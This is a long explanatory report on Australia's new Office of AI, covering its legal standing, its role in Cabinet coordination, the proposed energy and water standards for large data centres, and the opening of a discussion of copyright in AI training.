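| Source | What it could show | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year budget update | Any new money since May | December |
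| Portfolio additional estimates | Changes to the department's funding and staffing | February |
| Senate estimates hearings and written answers | The Office's headcount, secondments, pay levels and absorbed costs | October or November, February, and May or June |
| Portfolio budget statements | The department's planned spending and average staffing | With the May budget |
| Annual report for 2026–27 | Staff and spending in the Office's first year | October 2027 |

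The 2025–26 annual report covers a year that ended fifteen days before the Office existed, so it cannot give a full year's figures for it. Budget documents generally give staffing for a whole department, so they reveal little about a small unit unless it has its own funding measure.

Senate estimates hearings are the most likely source of details about the Office's staff and funding. Senators can ask how many people work in the Office, where they came from and whether the department received extra money for them, and officials who do not know can answer in writing later. The department also supplies its organisation chart for these hearings. Its October 2025 chart is among the papers on Parliament's website, so a chart newer than August's may also appear there.

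Spending on the public service's own AI tools, such as the central portal and the service-wide licence for Microsoft's Copilot assistant that Middleton describes, should not count as part of the Office's budget.

### Taylor's criticism and the case for central coordination

Opposition leader Angus Taylor attacked the Office on the morning of the speech. Braddish and Maher reported in their live coverage for The Nightly that he called it an "office inside his own office", asked what it was going to do, and said it was no answer to "create more jobs in your own office, in your own bureaucracy". Aaron Violi, the Opposition's science and technology spokesman, complained instead that Albanese should have shown leadership three years earlier.

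In the first phrase, Taylor confuses the Prime Minister's private office with the department. Hanson and Good work in the department, whose public servants are supposed to serve whichever party is in government. There are probably two layers of management between Hanson and Albanese.

His point about jobs is hard to test without a headcount, but it looks weak from the charts. The department added two senior posts for the Office but filled one of them internally, and within three weeks it had fewer senior posts overall. He would have a better case if the Office later gained a large staff and new money while the industry department kept all of its own AI officials, because taxpayers would then be paying twice for some of the same work.

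His question about what the Office would do is more serious. The department already coordinated policy through the Cabinet process and had a branch covering digital policy. A new unit could become one more body for departments to consult before they act, and if it only gathered other people's work, it could be busy for a long time without changing any decisions.

Andrew Charlton replied for the government the same day. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026), another AAP report, quoted him as saying that "many different departments within government" had a stake in AI, so the Prime Minister was bringing national leadership to it. It also quoted Albanese as arguing that a coordinated approach would give investors clearer and faster approvals and a simpler way to show they were complying with the rules.

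There is a reasonable case for putting the Office in the Prime Minister's department. The industry department wants investment, while the Attorney-General's Department has to consider artists' rights and the energy department has to consider the electricity grid. If the industry department coordinates the rules, the others may suspect it of favouring its own aims. The Prime Minister's department has less of a stake in any one of these aims, and it can take disputes to the Prime Minister, who chairs Cabinet. Capital Brief's *Anthony Albanese to create new 'Office of AI' under his department's control* described the move as bringing coordination under Albanese's control. That also makes it harder for him to blame a line department if the work stalls.

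Some people outside the government's leadership supported the same idea. Ed Husic, the former industry minister, told ABC Radio Sydney that it was good to see the government finally acting and that it could not take a "whack-a-mole approach" to AI's risks. In RMIT's *Why Australia's new office marks a turning point for AI governance*, Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences at the Melbourne university, pointed to public worries about energy, water, the location of data centres, job losses and copyright. No single line department handles all of these. The university summarised her as welcoming stronger oversight.

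Taylor also said that the government's first reaction should have been to make Australia secure and get it the best AI for cyber defence. The government could do this and also set up the Office. Cyber policy is Hanson's field, but Albanese left national security work with other ministers.

The Office's small size makes it easier for Albanese to answer the charge that he is adding bureaucracy, but it also raises doubts about what the Office can achieve. He asked it to coordinate work by at least eight ministers and help design a law that also depends on the states. With two senior officials, it would have to leave most of the detailed drafting to other departments and choose carefully which disputes to take up.

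## What legal powers the Office has

No law appears to give the Office of AI power to compel companies or other departments to act. It cannot license, inspect or fine a company, and it cannot direct another department. Its influence comes from working close to the Prime Minister and helping to prepare decisions that ministers and Parliament make.

### How Albanese could create it without Parliament

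The Constitution allows the Governor-General, who represents the King and acts on ministers' advice, to establish federal departments, but leaves their internal structure to the government. Under the Public Service Act 1999, a department's secretary manages it and employs its staff, so Steven Kennedy can open, rename or close a branch without asking Parliament. Albanese could therefore establish the Office "effective today" in a speech. Under the same Act, ministers cannot direct a secretary about the employment of a particular person, so Hanson's appointment was formally Kennedy's decision.

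A government can organise its own staff in this way, but it generally needs legislation to impose duties or penalties on anyone else. Creating the Office did not, for example, oblige data centre developers to respond to its enquiries.

### Whether any law or order gives it functions

No Act set up the Office, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet does not mention an Act, order or delegation on the Office's web page. The bill for the AI standards is not due in Parliament until early 2027.

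The government also divides its work through the Administrative Arrangements Order, which lists the subjects each department deals with and the Acts each minister administers. The Governor-General makes the order, and it is not a legislative instrument, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Administrative Arrangement Orders*. In February 2026 the latest version was dated 1 July 2025, as the Register's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2025) shows, so it could not have given the Office any responsibilities. The government may have amended it since, but the order deals with whole departments and their ministers, so even an amendment about AI would normally give the subject to the Prime Minister's department rather than a unit inside it.

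The order makes the industry department responsible for technology policy. InnovationAus' *Industry department given new ‘sovereign capability’ orders* reports that the May 2025 version adjusted that responsibility and added sovereign capability, roughly a country's ability to meet important needs itself. The government issued that version within hours of Ayres and Charlton being sworn in.

The only other way the Office could hold regulatory power is by delegation. Many Acts give a power to a minister or senior official and allow that person to delegate it to staff. Hanson very likely has routine delegations for spending and staffing, as most senior managers do, but no delegation of regulatory power to him or the Office is publicly known. Departments do not publish every delegation, so one could exist. Even then, the power would come from an Act that gives it to someone else, and Hanson could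 use it only within that Act's limits.

The people and bodies below can do what the Office cannot.

| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Enforce industry codes on harmful online material | The eSafety Commissioner |
| Enforce consumer law against a company selling an AI product | The competition and consumer regulator, and state agencies |
| Instruct a department to change its policy | Its minister, who must follow Cabinet's decisions |
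| Approve the site of a data centre | Usually a state or local planning authority |
| Change copyright law | Parliament |

The National AI Plan, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, relies heavily on the first two rows. Its chapter *Keep Australians safe* cites enforceable codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 and a Treasury review that found consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional goods and services.

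This division of work continued after the Office opened. On 20 July, the government released consumer safety priorities covering a digital duty of care, privacy, consumer protection and safety at work, according to Baker McKenzie. Six ministers, including Rowland and Wells but not Albanese, signed the media release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Each area already had a responsible minister, and any change to the law would go through that minister.

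On the day of the announcement, Greens senator David Shoebridge criticised the Office because it would not have statutory powers, SBS reported. He appears to be right about that. In The Daily Aus' *Prime Minister says he is setting up an “Office of AI”*, he called it "another door" for technology lobbyists to knock on and contrasted it with an independent regulator. His comment about lobbyists is a prediction, and lobbyists would also approach a regulator.

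### How the Office can influence decisions

The Office's most direct way to influence departments is to advise the Prime Minister. Albanese approves Cabinet's agenda and has promised a bill, so ministers know that the Office's objections may reach him. He can ask a minister to change course, and the minister can then instruct a department. If he loses interest in AI, departments will have much less reason to listen to the Office.

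The Office can also call departments together, ask what each is doing and press them to agree on a common position. It can run public consultations, but it has no power to demand documents, so a company can leave its planned data centre's electricity use out of its submission.

Preparing the bill may matter more than any of this. Departmental officials write the instructions that specialist lawyers in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel use to draft the government's bills. In those instructions, officials have to settle questions that a Cabinet decision may leave open, such as which companies the rules cover, what records they must keep and what happens if they break the rules. Ministers can reject the result and Parliament can amend it, but both start from a text that officials have shaped. The government has not said how the Office and the industry department will share this work.

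Cabinet's rules can strengthen a unit without its own Act. The 15th edition of the *Cabinet Handbook*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, told departments to pay particular attention to whether they needed to consult the Office for Women. This let that office see other ministers' plans early. The department last updated the current edition on 21 July 2026, six days after Albanese's speech. It is unclear whether this edition includes a similar instruction for the Office of AI.

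When several ministers have an interest in a Cabinet proposal, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet generally prefers one or two key ministers to sponsor it. If two do, both must agree to its text and recommendations, so either can hold it up.

Charlton, who is both an assistant minister and the Cabinet Secretary, could bring a proposal if the senior minister in his portfolio agreed. A Cabinet minister would have to co-sponsor it unless Charlton, as Cabinet Secretary, agreed otherwise. But the AI bill is important enough that a Cabinet minister will almost certainly sponsor it.

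### A dispute between two departments

Suppose the industry department wants to let a large data centre open once its developer has signed contracts for new power supply, but the energy department wants the new power stations running first. The industry minister is sponsoring the proposal, which Cabinet will consider on a Monday. This example is invented, but it follows the handbook's consultation stages.

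The Office would probably invite officials from both departments to a meeting before anyone circulated a draft. It could ask the energy department how much a two-year gap would strain the grid, and ask the industry department how many projects a stricter rule would drive away. It might then suggest a compromise that let a data centre open early but draw only limited power until its new supply was connected. That would settle many disputes, but in this one the energy department refuses.

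1. **Monday, two weeks before Cabinet.** The industry department circulates the exposure draft. Other departments generally get at least five business days to read it. The energy department objects in writing, and the two ministers try to settle the issue themselves.
2. **Monday, one week before.** The coordination final goes out. The energy department repeats its objection in its half-page of advice, which ministers will read. The Prime Minister's department can add a half-page too, and the Office would probably draft it.
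3. **Wednesday before the meeting.** Ministers receive the final version. The Office would normally help write a separate briefing for Albanese, in which it can recommend the compromise and explain why the energy department dislikes it.
4. **Monday.** Cabinet discusses the proposal. If ministers cannot reach a collective decision, Albanese's view prevails.

Suppose Cabinet adopts the compromise. The energy minister then has to support it publicly, the energy department has to follow its minister, and officials write the power limit into the drafting instructions. The Office would have been involved in nearly every step, but the energy department would change its position because of Cabinet's decision, not because the Office told it to.

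The Office would be much less useful in a dispute with a state government, which Cabinet cannot bind, or over a decision that an Act gives to a regulator.

### An office compared with a statutory body

Albanese could have asked Parliament to create a separate AI body. The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives from having work ripped off* reports that he kept the Office in his department because the challenge was national and AI reached across every portfolio. The table compares his choice with a typical statutory regulator, though the details vary from Act to Act.

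| | Office of AI | Typical statutory regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The day of the announcement | After Parliament passes an Act |
| Route to the Prime Minister | Through his own department | Usually through another minister |
| Powers over companies | None | Those in its Act |
| Independence | Works for the government of the day | Ministers often cannot direct individual decisions |
| Reporting | Through the department | Usually its own annual report to Parliament |
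| Closure | A government decision | Generally another Act |

An office was a sensible choice for the job Albanese described in July. A regulator would have needed its own bill before it could help prepare the bill for the standards. Negotiating between ministers would also have been awkward for an independent regulator, because it would have had to take sides in political arguments and later apply the outcome impartially.

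The drawbacks become more serious once there are rules to enforce. Officials who report to the Prime Minister would find it hard to convince anyone that they were treating a large investor like any other company if he had welcomed its project. The public would also see less of their work, since Cabinet documents are generally exempt from freedom of information requests.

Parliament can still question the Office's staff. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Opening Statement* (2026) for the February Senate estimates hearings lists officers from the Office for Women among those due to appear, and senators could call Hanson in the same way. But officials can decline to reveal their advice to Cabinet, and no Act requires the Office to publish its own report.

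A government can also combine the two models by having a unit within a department apply rules that have legal force. Civil aviation, Albanese's example, began roughly this way, when the government set up a civil aviation branch inside the Department of Defence after the Air Navigation Act 1920. Parliament could give an official in the Office powers under the AI standards, though this would not make the official independent of the government.

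A later prime minister could close the Office as quickly as Albanese opened it. Kennedy or his successor would move the staff to other work, and Parliament would not have to vote. The government could also return AI policy to the industry department, or give it to a new department, by changing the Administrative Arrangements Order if necessary. On 13 May 2025, the Governor-General revoked the earlier arrangements and made a new order, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. Six weeks later she signed amendments, including changes to the Attorney-General's Department, and Albanese countersigned them. The amendments took effect within five days of her signature (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Amendments to the Administrative Arrangements Order*, 2025).

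Closing a statutory body is harder because a government generally needs a majority in both houses of Parliament, though the government can weaken such a body without a vote by leaving posts empty. Once Parliament had passed the AI standards, they would remain law even if a new prime minister closed the Office.

### Researchers on whether coordination is enough

Australian researchers mostly welcomed the Office but disagreed about what else the country needed. Scimex published dozens of their reactions, nearly all from the day of the speech. These were quick comments, not studies, so they are better evidence of what specialists wanted than of what would work.

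Few objected to the Office's position within government. Jessamy Perriam of the Australian National University thought it had two key indicators of success for a new government office, senior support and a central position. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026), said there had been little evidence of national coordination with the states and that the government had given little detail about what the standards would mean.

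Several of her colleagues wanted more than coordination. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance, listed "teeth" among the four things the Office needed and called for enforceable requirements, with consequences when systems fail. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist, said the Office's value would depend partly on clear authority and the ability to hold agencies and companies accountable. The Office cannot meet either demand with its current powers. It can identify the regulator responsible for a harmful system, but it cannot penalise the company that made the system.

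Eduardo Velloso, also a computer scientist at Sydney, recalled that organisations produced close to 100 sets of AI ethics principles around 2018 and 2019, often in tension with each other and with no means of enforcement. This is a good argument against another voluntary code. It applies less to the mandatory standards Albanese proposed, but Velloso also worried more broadly that rules flexible enough to keep up with AI might be too vague to enforce.

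Others pointed to legal gaps that coordination alone could not close. Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, told Scimex that existing Australian laws were inadequate. He said, for example, that using generative AI to develop a biological weapon might not be illegal. A 1976 Act already bans developing such weapons, so he presumably meant early design work, which would fit his comparison with someone who buys all the parts of a machine gun and leaves them unassembled on a coffee table. If he is right about the gap, the Office could bring the relevant departments together to propose an offence, but only Parliament could create it.

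Joel Pearson, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, made a similar point about jobs. He noted that data centres would have a legal duty to add power to the grid, but employers would have no duty to warn, retrain or support workers before automating their roles. "Wanting is not a mechanism," he said of the government's hope that AI would create good jobs. Vinh Bui of Southern Cross wanted Australia to certify the AI agents that operate there, which would need a body with the power to refuse certification.

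Most of these researchers asked for enforceable rules but did not specify a single AI Act or a new regulator. David Tuffley of Griffith University was more worried about regulation that "arrives late or lands heavily", because companies could then build the technology in other countries, under those countries' rules. But he still wanted a unified framework to replace voluntary guidelines and separate departmental projects.

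Rita Matulionyte (2026), a law academic at Macquarie University, pointed out in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* that the EU's AI Office coordinates the implementation of the EU's AI Act. Australia has no comparable Act for its Office to implement. She thought Australia's choice of "softer standards" and coordination over mandatory guardrails was in line with international trends, since the EU was weakening and delaying parts of its law and Japan relied on voluntary guidance. "Softer" fits the government's July position on the safety of AI systems, but it fits the data centre rules less well, since she described them as a legal obligation. She still wanted much more work on deepfakes, misinformation and health apps.

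Albanese said in the speech that the government did not aim to legislate for every risk. He wanted the flexibility to learn from other countries and deal with issues in real time. When Sarah Ferguson asked him on the ABC's 7.30 programme about the switch to more central control, he said the alternative was to let AI take its course "without any control or regulation" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Television interview*).

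This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a detailed rule for every use of AI, since Parliament would struggle to keep such a law up to date. But it does not address the concern raised by Johnson and Zomaya, who wanted someone to have the authority to act when a system fails. An Act can set general duties and let a regulator update the details, which would give Albanese much of the flexibility he asked for.

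By November the government had accepted that it needed an enforcer, at least for the most capable models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report on the American network's site, says that Albanese plans a regulator with financial penalties for companies that break the new standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that the AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, would independently assess models. Neither report mentions a role for the Office of AI in enforcement.

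## Rules for large data centres

The Office's first large task was the data centre part of the AI standards. Albanese wanted a bill in Parliament early in 2027, which left little more than six months to settle who would pay for new power stations, grid upgrades and water pipes. The Office ran the public consultation on these questions, but the energy minister, the electricity market bodies and the states did most of the work on electricity, and some had started before the Office existed.

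### The March expectations

The industry department published the data centre expectations, which covered skills as well as power and water, in March 2026. The Australian Government's *Australia's expectations for data centres*, a guide for businesses, says operators should train local workers, for example through apprenticeships, and work with unions and education providers to fill skills gaps. The government planned to give priority to proposals that used renewable energy and did not put pressure on power prices, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). A project that did not meet the expectations might therefore wait longer for federal approval.

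The data centre industry's association agreed that operators should use less power when the grid is short of power, but warned that environmental regulations limited their use of backup generators and batteries to help the grid, as W.Media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* reports. It also questioned why the government expected the largest cloud companies to offer access to computing power on favourable terms, since that is normally a commercial matter. The concern about backup generators became more important in July, when Albanese promised to make power reductions compulsory.

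Environmental groups doubted that a voluntary list would change much. Greenpeace argued that without enforceable requirements the industry would rely more on gas than on wind and solar, according to PV Tech's *Greenpeace warns AI data centre rollout threatens to derail Australia’s clean energy transition*. One weakness of voluntary schemes is that a company can buy renewable energy certificates from an existing wind farm, which adds no new renewable generation.

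The same article cites modelling by the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, which found that growth in data centres could raise wholesale electricity prices by 26% in New South Wales and 23% in Victoria by 2035 if no extra renewable generation and storage is built. Prices would rise mostly because the grid would burn more gas at peak times. The figures are more a warning than a forecast, since some new supply will certainly be built, but the risk of higher prices helps explain why energy ministers were already involved.

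### The July promise and the energy market bodies

In his July speech, Albanese said that the next generation of large data centres would have to be "net-generators, not net-users" of electricity (W.Media's *Australian Government to mandate national rules for AI data centres*). He meant that they would put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. A data centre could do this by underwriting a solar farm elsewhere, typically with a long contract to buy the output, so that the developer could borrow the money to build it.

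Less than two weeks later, the federal, state and territory energy ministers discussed the plan. They supported national standards, although Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed them, according to *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (Reid, Solia and colleagues, 2026). They also agreed that a data centre's new renewable supply should be in the same state or territory as the centre, unless the state or territory opted out. Queensland had been the only holdout in May, National Account reported.

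The ministers had asked for advice from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the detailed rules for the National Electricity Market, the grid that serves the eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs that grid from day to day, and the Australian Energy Regulator enforces the rules. The AEMC (2026) wrote in its summary for the ministers that they were worried about data centres driving up prices and emissions and making supply less reliable. In its longer assessment, the AEMC (2026) also saw an opportunity, because a customer with steady demand for many years can help finance new power stations.

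The AEMC published its advice on 5 August. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) describes four recommendations:

- Data centres should buy and hand in renewable energy certificates to match their electricity use. The certificates would be sorted by time of day and would eventually have to come from new generators.
- They should hold contracts for enough "firm" power, meaning power available when the wind and sun are not, to cover their demand. Some of these contracts should support new generators and storage.
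- Centres above a certain size should register with AEMO, which could then forecast their demand and direct them to reduce it in an emergency.
- Centres should get an easier path to connection if they locate behind a battery or other source of firm power. They could also volunteer for a connection agreement that limits their demand at times.

Chris Bowen, the Minister for Climate Change and Energy, had asked the AEMC to change the rules on who pays for the grid. Under his proposals, a data centre that connects to a local distribution network would also pay for any upgrades to the high-voltage transmission network that it made necessary. It would probably also have to provide cash or a bank guarantee, so that other customers would not be left with the bill if it closed early.

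Bowen also wanted network companies to publish details of existing and prospective data centre connections. This would be useful because many of the 44 or so projects seeking 11 gigawatts in New South Wales are probably speculative, and a network company that built for all of them would waste a great deal of money. If they all went ahead and ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 77 terawatt-hours a year. Arche Energy's *New connection rules are making BESS a necessity for data centres* cites AEMO projections of 34.5 terawatt-hours for data centres by 2049–50, up from about 3.9 in 2024–25.

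Neither Mallesons nor Reid and colleagues mention the Office in their accounts of this work. The energy ministers commissioned the advice, the AEMC wrote it, and Bowen asked for the rule changes.

### National Cabinet and the dispute over renewables

The federal government does not have primary control over electricity. The states in the National Electricity Market and the Australian Capital Territory apply a shared electricity law, and Mallesons thought Queensland's opposition would probably make that law hard to change. The AEMC had suggested instead that a federal Act impose the renewable certificate duty and that the AEMC handle the rest through its own rules.

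Bowen said in early August that the federal government would use all its powers, including legislation, despite state opposition. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules over Queensland’s objection* that this raised constitutional questions. The federal Parliament can make laws about trading corporations, and companies own most large data centres, so a legal duty on developers would probably be less open to legal challenge than an attempt to tell a state how to run its power stations.

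Albanese took the plan to the premiers and chief ministers at National Cabinet on 26 August. Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, wanted his state to choose its own energy mix, including coal and gas. The Northern Territory's chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, objected to federal interference in energy and investment, though she supported national consistency on water, location and data security.

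The leaders agreed that the federal government would work with them on "consistent mandatory standards for data centre energy, water and land-use", and on skills and training. Albanese said they had reached a common position that recognised differences between states, and that he did not want "eight different systems operating around the country". Information Age reported that the plan would not force Queensland or the Northern Territory to require renewable energy. Dan Tehan, the Opposition's energy spokesman, said Albanese had "clearly been rolled".

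Two days later, Bowen told the ABC that the standards would apply everywhere, with "no exceptions and no carve-outs". He said the only change was that a state-owned electricity company could apply to the federal government if it claimed it could supply a data centre more cheaply than renewables. Reid and colleagues take this to mean that governments could apply to rely on cheaper existing generation, including fossil fuels, instead of investing in new renewables.

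Bowen's account is compatible with the first reports, but the exception could still be large. The Northern Territory's electricity system is publicly owned, and the Queensland government owns much of the heavy infrastructure in its system. A paid-off coal-fired power station may also look cheap next to a new wind farm. Bowen did not explain which costs would count. If the government compares only the old station's running costs with the full cost of the wind farm, Queensland could win many of these applications, but coal will look worse if the government also counts the station's repairs and eventual replacement.

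Before the meeting, Industry Minister Tim Ayres had said that clean energy would come first, in a system of solar and wind backed by gas and storage (Renew Economy). Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young said afterwards that Labor had "opened the door to more gas, more pollution". An opinion article in The Point (2026) argued that data centres running on gas or coal could offset their emissions on paper while continuing to pollute.

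The Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, thought a fossil-fuelled data centre boom in the north was unlikely, partly because electricity there is expensive. It was more concerned about New South Wales and Victoria, where growth would slow if companies could not build wind and solar farms as fast as data centres. I find this worry more persuasive because most of the demand is in the south, although a generous exemption could still attract some projects to Queensland.

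### The September consultation paper

After National Cabinet, the work moved to the Office. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* describes the Office as the main coordinator of the government's talks with industry and trading partners about the framework. On 17 September the Prime Minister's department announced a public consultation, which ran from 18 September to 9 October and took submissions through the Office's pages on the department's website (PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure in Australia* (2026)). Three weeks is a short time for a local council or community group to respond to proposals on energy, water and planning. The department said it would consider the responses alongside targeted meetings and continuing work with the states.

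PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) has one set of requirements for large data centres and another for AI training, creative work and security. Mills's *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (2026) gives the proposed size thresholds.

| Capacity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 30 megawatts | Outside the standards |
| 30 to 100 megawatts | Baseline energy and water requirements |
| Above 100 megawatts, or a combined portfolio of 150 megawatts | Heavier obligations, including community engagement and workforce development |

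The portfolio test makes it harder for a company to avoid the heavier obligations by building several medium-sized centres instead of one large one. The lower threshold still gives developers a reason to keep a centre to 29 megawatts. Which centres reach the thresholds also depends on whether the government measures the power demand of the whole site or only the computers, because cooling can add a good deal to the total.

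Large centres would have to underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset their total electricity demand, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Batteries, pumped hydro or gas would provide firm power to back up this generation. Operators would pay for their grid connections and the extra water infrastructure they needed, and cut their consumption when the regional grid was under stress. They would also have to become net producers of clean energy "over time", which sounds looser than Albanese's promise in July.

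The department groups the other proposals under broad aims. Centres should use water efficiently, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, engage "meaningfully" with residents and councils, and help to build skills. These aims are close to the March expectations, but they are harder to turn into law than a duty to buy certificates, which a regulator can count. To decide whether a developer has engaged meaningfully, a regulator would need a more specific requirement, such as a minimum consultation period or a duty to publish the developer's answers to objections.

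### What a 120-megawatt centre would owe

A 120-megawatt data centre in New South Wales running at an average of 80% of capacity would draw 96 megawatts and use about 841,000 megawatt-hours a year. That is more than a fifth of what all Australian data centres used in 2024–25.

**New supply.** Each renewable certificate represents one megawatt-hour, so the centre would need about 841,000 a year. New South Wales's own guidelines call for contracts of at least ten years with new renewable generators. At least 40% must be wind, and storage must be able to supply a quarter of the generating capacity for four hours (Corrs Chambers Westgarth). If wind farms average 35% of their maximum output and solar farms 25%, the company would have to underwrite about 330 megawatts of generation (132 of wind and 198 of solar) and about 83 megawatts of batteries.

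Over a year, this supply would match the centre's consumption. But on an average night the wind farms would produce only about 46 megawatts, less than half of what the centre needs. The batteries could cover the gap for several hours, then the grid would have to supply the rest, probably with some coal or gas. This is why the AEMC wants certificates for different times of day. If the government counts only the annual total, a company can meet its target with cheap midday solar and still add to demand at night.

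The company would pay for its own grid connection and, if Bowen's rule changes go ahead, for the wider grid upgrades its demand required. The amount would depend heavily on the site. Reid and colleagues put network charges at 40–50% of an industrial customer's energy bill, so location could matter to the company as much as the price of electricity.

**Reducing demand.** The government has not settled how often centres would have to cut their electricity use. If this centre cut its consumption by a quarter for three hours on ten days a year, it would use 720 megawatt-hours less, a reduction of under 0.1% of its annual use. However, the operator might have promised its customers uninterrupted service. It could pause AI training more easily than a bank's payment system.

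The company would have to limit its water use and pay for any new pipes or treatment works. Cooling systems that use less water often need more electricity, so strict water rules could force it to buy more certificates. Because the centre is above 100 megawatts, the company would also have heavier duties on community engagement and training.

It is not yet clear who would have to meet these requirements. One company may own a data centre's building, another may run it and a third may rent most of the computers. Reid and colleagues point out that the government has not decided which of them would be responsible for the renewable and firm power requirements.

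### State approvals and compliance

The consultation paper says the standards will "complement, not duplicate" state and territory planning and approval processes. The company in the example would still need planning approval from New South Wales, and the federal standards would add further duties. The state promises a 75-day assessment and a dedicated contact for projects that follow its guidelines, so developers have good reason to satisfy the state first.

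Avoiding duplication will be harder for electricity. New South Wales asks for particular contracts with a minimum share of wind, while the federal scheme would probably use certificates. A company could sign a ten-year contract that satisfies the state but provides some certificates for the wrong hours under the federal scheme. Bowen has said that states may set stricter requirements. The Office could usefully encourage both governments to accept the same contracts as evidence, but New South Wales would have to agree.

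The state is also proposing a different size threshold. Its Electricity Infrastructure Investment Amendment Bill, introduced on 5 August, would let its energy minister control grid access for users with connections of 5 megawatts or more. A 20-megawatt centre could therefore be outside the federal standards and still have to pay for grid upgrades under state law. Victoria, which supported the National Cabinet decision, published its own plan in September covering land, energy, water and jobs (Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026)).

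Several bodies would probably share responsibility for checking compliance. The first three rows below follow the AEMC's advice and how the certificate scheme already works. The other rows are inferences from who does similar work now.

| Duty | Likely to check it |
|---|---|
| Renewable certificates | The Clean Energy Regulator, which runs the existing voluntary scheme |
| Contracts for firm power | The Australian Energy Regulator |
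| Reducing demand in an emergency | AEMO |
| Location and local effects | State and local planning authorities |
| Water use | State water authorities and local suppliers |
| Community engagement and skills | No obvious body |

The Office does not appear in the table because it has no enforcement powers. The AI regulator that Albanese announced in November could take responsibility for the last row, or even oversee all the rows, but reports of the announcement focused on the most capable AI models. If each body checks only its own part, a developer will still have to deal with half a dozen authorities, which business groups hoped the Office would change.

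### Responses to the proposals

The department does not appear to have published the submissions or a response to them, but the main groups' positions are fairly clear from their reactions to the paper and from earlier consultations.

Environmental critics thought the proposals were too weak. On the day the consultation opened, Hannam (2026) reported doubts that the government was still determined to power new centres with renewables and minimise their emissions and waste, in *"Massive loophole:" Consultation paper stokes doubt on data centre emissions, wind and solar mandates*. In May, the Climate Council (2026), an advocacy group, had told the New South Wales government that it should build best-practice requirements into planning approvals. The council argued that data centres could speed up the shift to renewables if governments set the rules early, and did not oppose them as such.

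The industry wants the investment but is wary of the details. Belinda Dennett, head of the industry body Data Centres Australia, warned that without local data centres Australia would become a "client state" that depends on foreign technology (SBS). A report her organisation commissioned, released on the day of the National Cabinet meeting, argued that Australia was the best-placed country in the Asia-Pacific to supply low-emissions computing. If so, this weakens the case for exempting coal and gas, because clean power is part of what Australia can sell.

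Developers' lawyers have concentrated on whether the new rules will cover projects already under way. New grid rules often exempt projects that have already applied for a connection, but Bowen's requests mentioned no exemption. Mallesons expected the changes to apply broadly, possibly even to centres already seeking a connection. Without an exemption, a company that has priced its contracts under the old rules could face much higher charges. A generous exemption would leave a large share of the centres in the current boom outside the new rules.

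In the paper's introduction, the government tells communities that large data centres cannot drive up energy bills or threaten scarce water, and tells investors that Australia "cannot afford to forgo" them. These aims are compatible if developers are willing to pay the extra costs. Reid and colleagues expect operators to pass on to their customers any costs they cannot absorb, so Australian businesses may pay a little more for cloud services instead of paying more for electricity. That seems a reasonable trade, provided the rules bring new supply.

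### The October rule change and the bill

The most significant later development was a proposal by the energy minister, Bowen, to change the electricity market rules. *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* (Hannam, 2026) reported on 29 October that, under the changes, data centres could have to power down to help keep the grid stable. This resembles the AEMC's advice that centres without enough firm contracts should be among the first to lose power in a shortage. The threat of disconnection may be a stronger incentive for data centre operators than a fine.

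The AEMC was also finishing technical standards for how large centres behave during a grid fault. Many centres can switch to backup power almost instantly when the grid is disturbed, and if several do so together, the sudden drop in demand can make the disturbance worse. The draft rule would require them to stay connected. The AEMC planned to make its final decision in late October.

A standard rule change takes six to twelve months, so the AEMC could decide on Bowen's August requests around the time the bill reaches Parliament or some months later. Once governments have settled the policy, the AEMC expects the certificate duty to take another 12 months to implement, and registration and the new connection arrangements to take 24 to 36 months. Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly in 2027, some of the duties may not apply until 2029 or 2030, by which time developers could have built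 many of the centres now planned.

When the consultation opened in September, the government still expected to legislate early in 2027. Before then, the Office and its partner departments have to settle the size thresholds, the test for Queensland's exemption, the treatment of projects already under way and the choice of regulator, and get Cabinet's approval. They could meet the date by putting only general duties in the bill and leaving the numbers to regulations. Parliament would then vote on the principle that data centres should cover the costs they create, and ministers and the energy market bodies would decide the amounts later.

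## Copyright and the training of AI models

The planned bill must also settle whose work companies can use to train models in those data centres. The Office's job includes helping to bring AI training to Australia, while the government has promised creators strong protection. By early December 2026, ministers had ruled out one way to do both and suggested several others, but had not published a draft law.

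### Why training involves copying

A company that trains a language model collects an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and news articles. It stores copies, removes duplicates and splits the text into short pieces represented as numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece, and software adjusts the model's internal settings to improve its predictions. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages, although it does not hold the text as a set of files.

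Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying it. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, explains that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. A model can learn the rules of cricket from a book without infringing anyone's rights in those rules. But the company training it has still copied the book, so the legal problem exists even if the model never repeats a sentence.

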